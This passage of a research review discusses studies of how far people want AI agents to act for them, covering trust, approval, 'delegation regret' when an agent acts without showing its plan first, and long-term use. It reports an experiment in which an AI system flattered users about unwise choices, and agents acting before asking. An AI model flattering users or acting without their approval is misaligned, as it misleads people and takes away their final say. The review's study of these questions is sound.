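The Delft finding that acceptance depends on the situation holds up well. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI system to do, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Physical health averaged 1.95 and mental health 1.51. For almost a third of the mental health tasks, people wanted no automation.

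Wheeler and colleagues found that trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to hand over to it. People who feared that life would become less fulfilling wanted to hand over less. General attitudes to AI and worries about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for such judgements about the task. Privacy worries were greatest for mental health and personal finance. The researchers did not ask what friends or family would think, so their results neither support nor contradict the Delft finding about the subjective norm.

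The respondents also described in their own words how they would like the AI to work. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. Some answers fit this conclusion well, such as a request that the AI find appointment times but ask before confirming one. However, only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly mentioned approval, choice or a right to overrule the agent. Other respondents may have taken that right for granted, but the figure doesn't show that most people would insist on it.

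These were again imagined situations, and most of the respondents already knew AI systems well. The low scores for health are less discouraging for behaviour support agents than they seem, because these agents help users like Bob do a task themselves, such as cycling to work. Someone who would never hand over a health task may still welcome a reminder or a suggestion.

People seem to act on such suggestions, even in personal matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

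People distinguish more sharply between advice and action when they use a real agent. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students gave it five tasks and rated it from 1 to 5 after each. They were happy to let it search a folder or plan two days of work. Their trust was lowest, at 3.10, when it had to write and send an email to a professor, and their wish for it to ask first reached 4.65.

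The researchers explain that the email can't be taken back and somebody else sees it. Checking that an assignment was ready to submit had higher stakes but caused less concern, because the students could verify the result. An offer to an employer also can't be taken back, and the person who sees it has power over the sender, like Bianca's boss. One email task among 20 students can't separate these influences, but it suggests the Delft group was sensible to leave the last step to the user.

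Pochampally and colleagues also describe what they call *delegation regret*. Students were unhappy when the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success. With the employee's contract, the agent might get her exactly the days at home she wanted, and she might still wish it had asked her first.

### Do people keep using them?

Whether people still use a behaviour-support agent months later matters much more than how they respond in a single session. There is little evidence about long-term use. Project Deal lasted a week, and the students' sessions with OpenClaw lasted 45 minutes. Children did try a working version of Kayal's location-sharing app, but in sessions of about an hour.

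One of the longer studies, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), is a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app for students in which an AI coach called Sunnie checks in with users and suggests short well-being activities. The researchers tested whether the app improves well-being, protects it from declining, or both. A trial like this can establish whether an agent helps the people who receive it, but not whether they would have looked for it themselves or would keep it for a year.

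Continued use can also be a misleading goal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title gives the main result, describes a study of 1,400 American adults. Those in the AI groups discussed personal problems with an AI system 12 times over three weeks. The system flattered some of them, challenged others and stayed neutral with the rest. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. Every week, they asked whether people would rather take personal advice from AI or from another person.

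The example of John and the gym would have fitted this experiment. John might like an agent that agrees with him every time he stays on the sofa, and keep it for years without his blood pressure improving. To find out whether he accepts the support he originally asked for, designers need to record whether he exercises as well as how often he opens the app, and to keep recording both after the study stops paying him.
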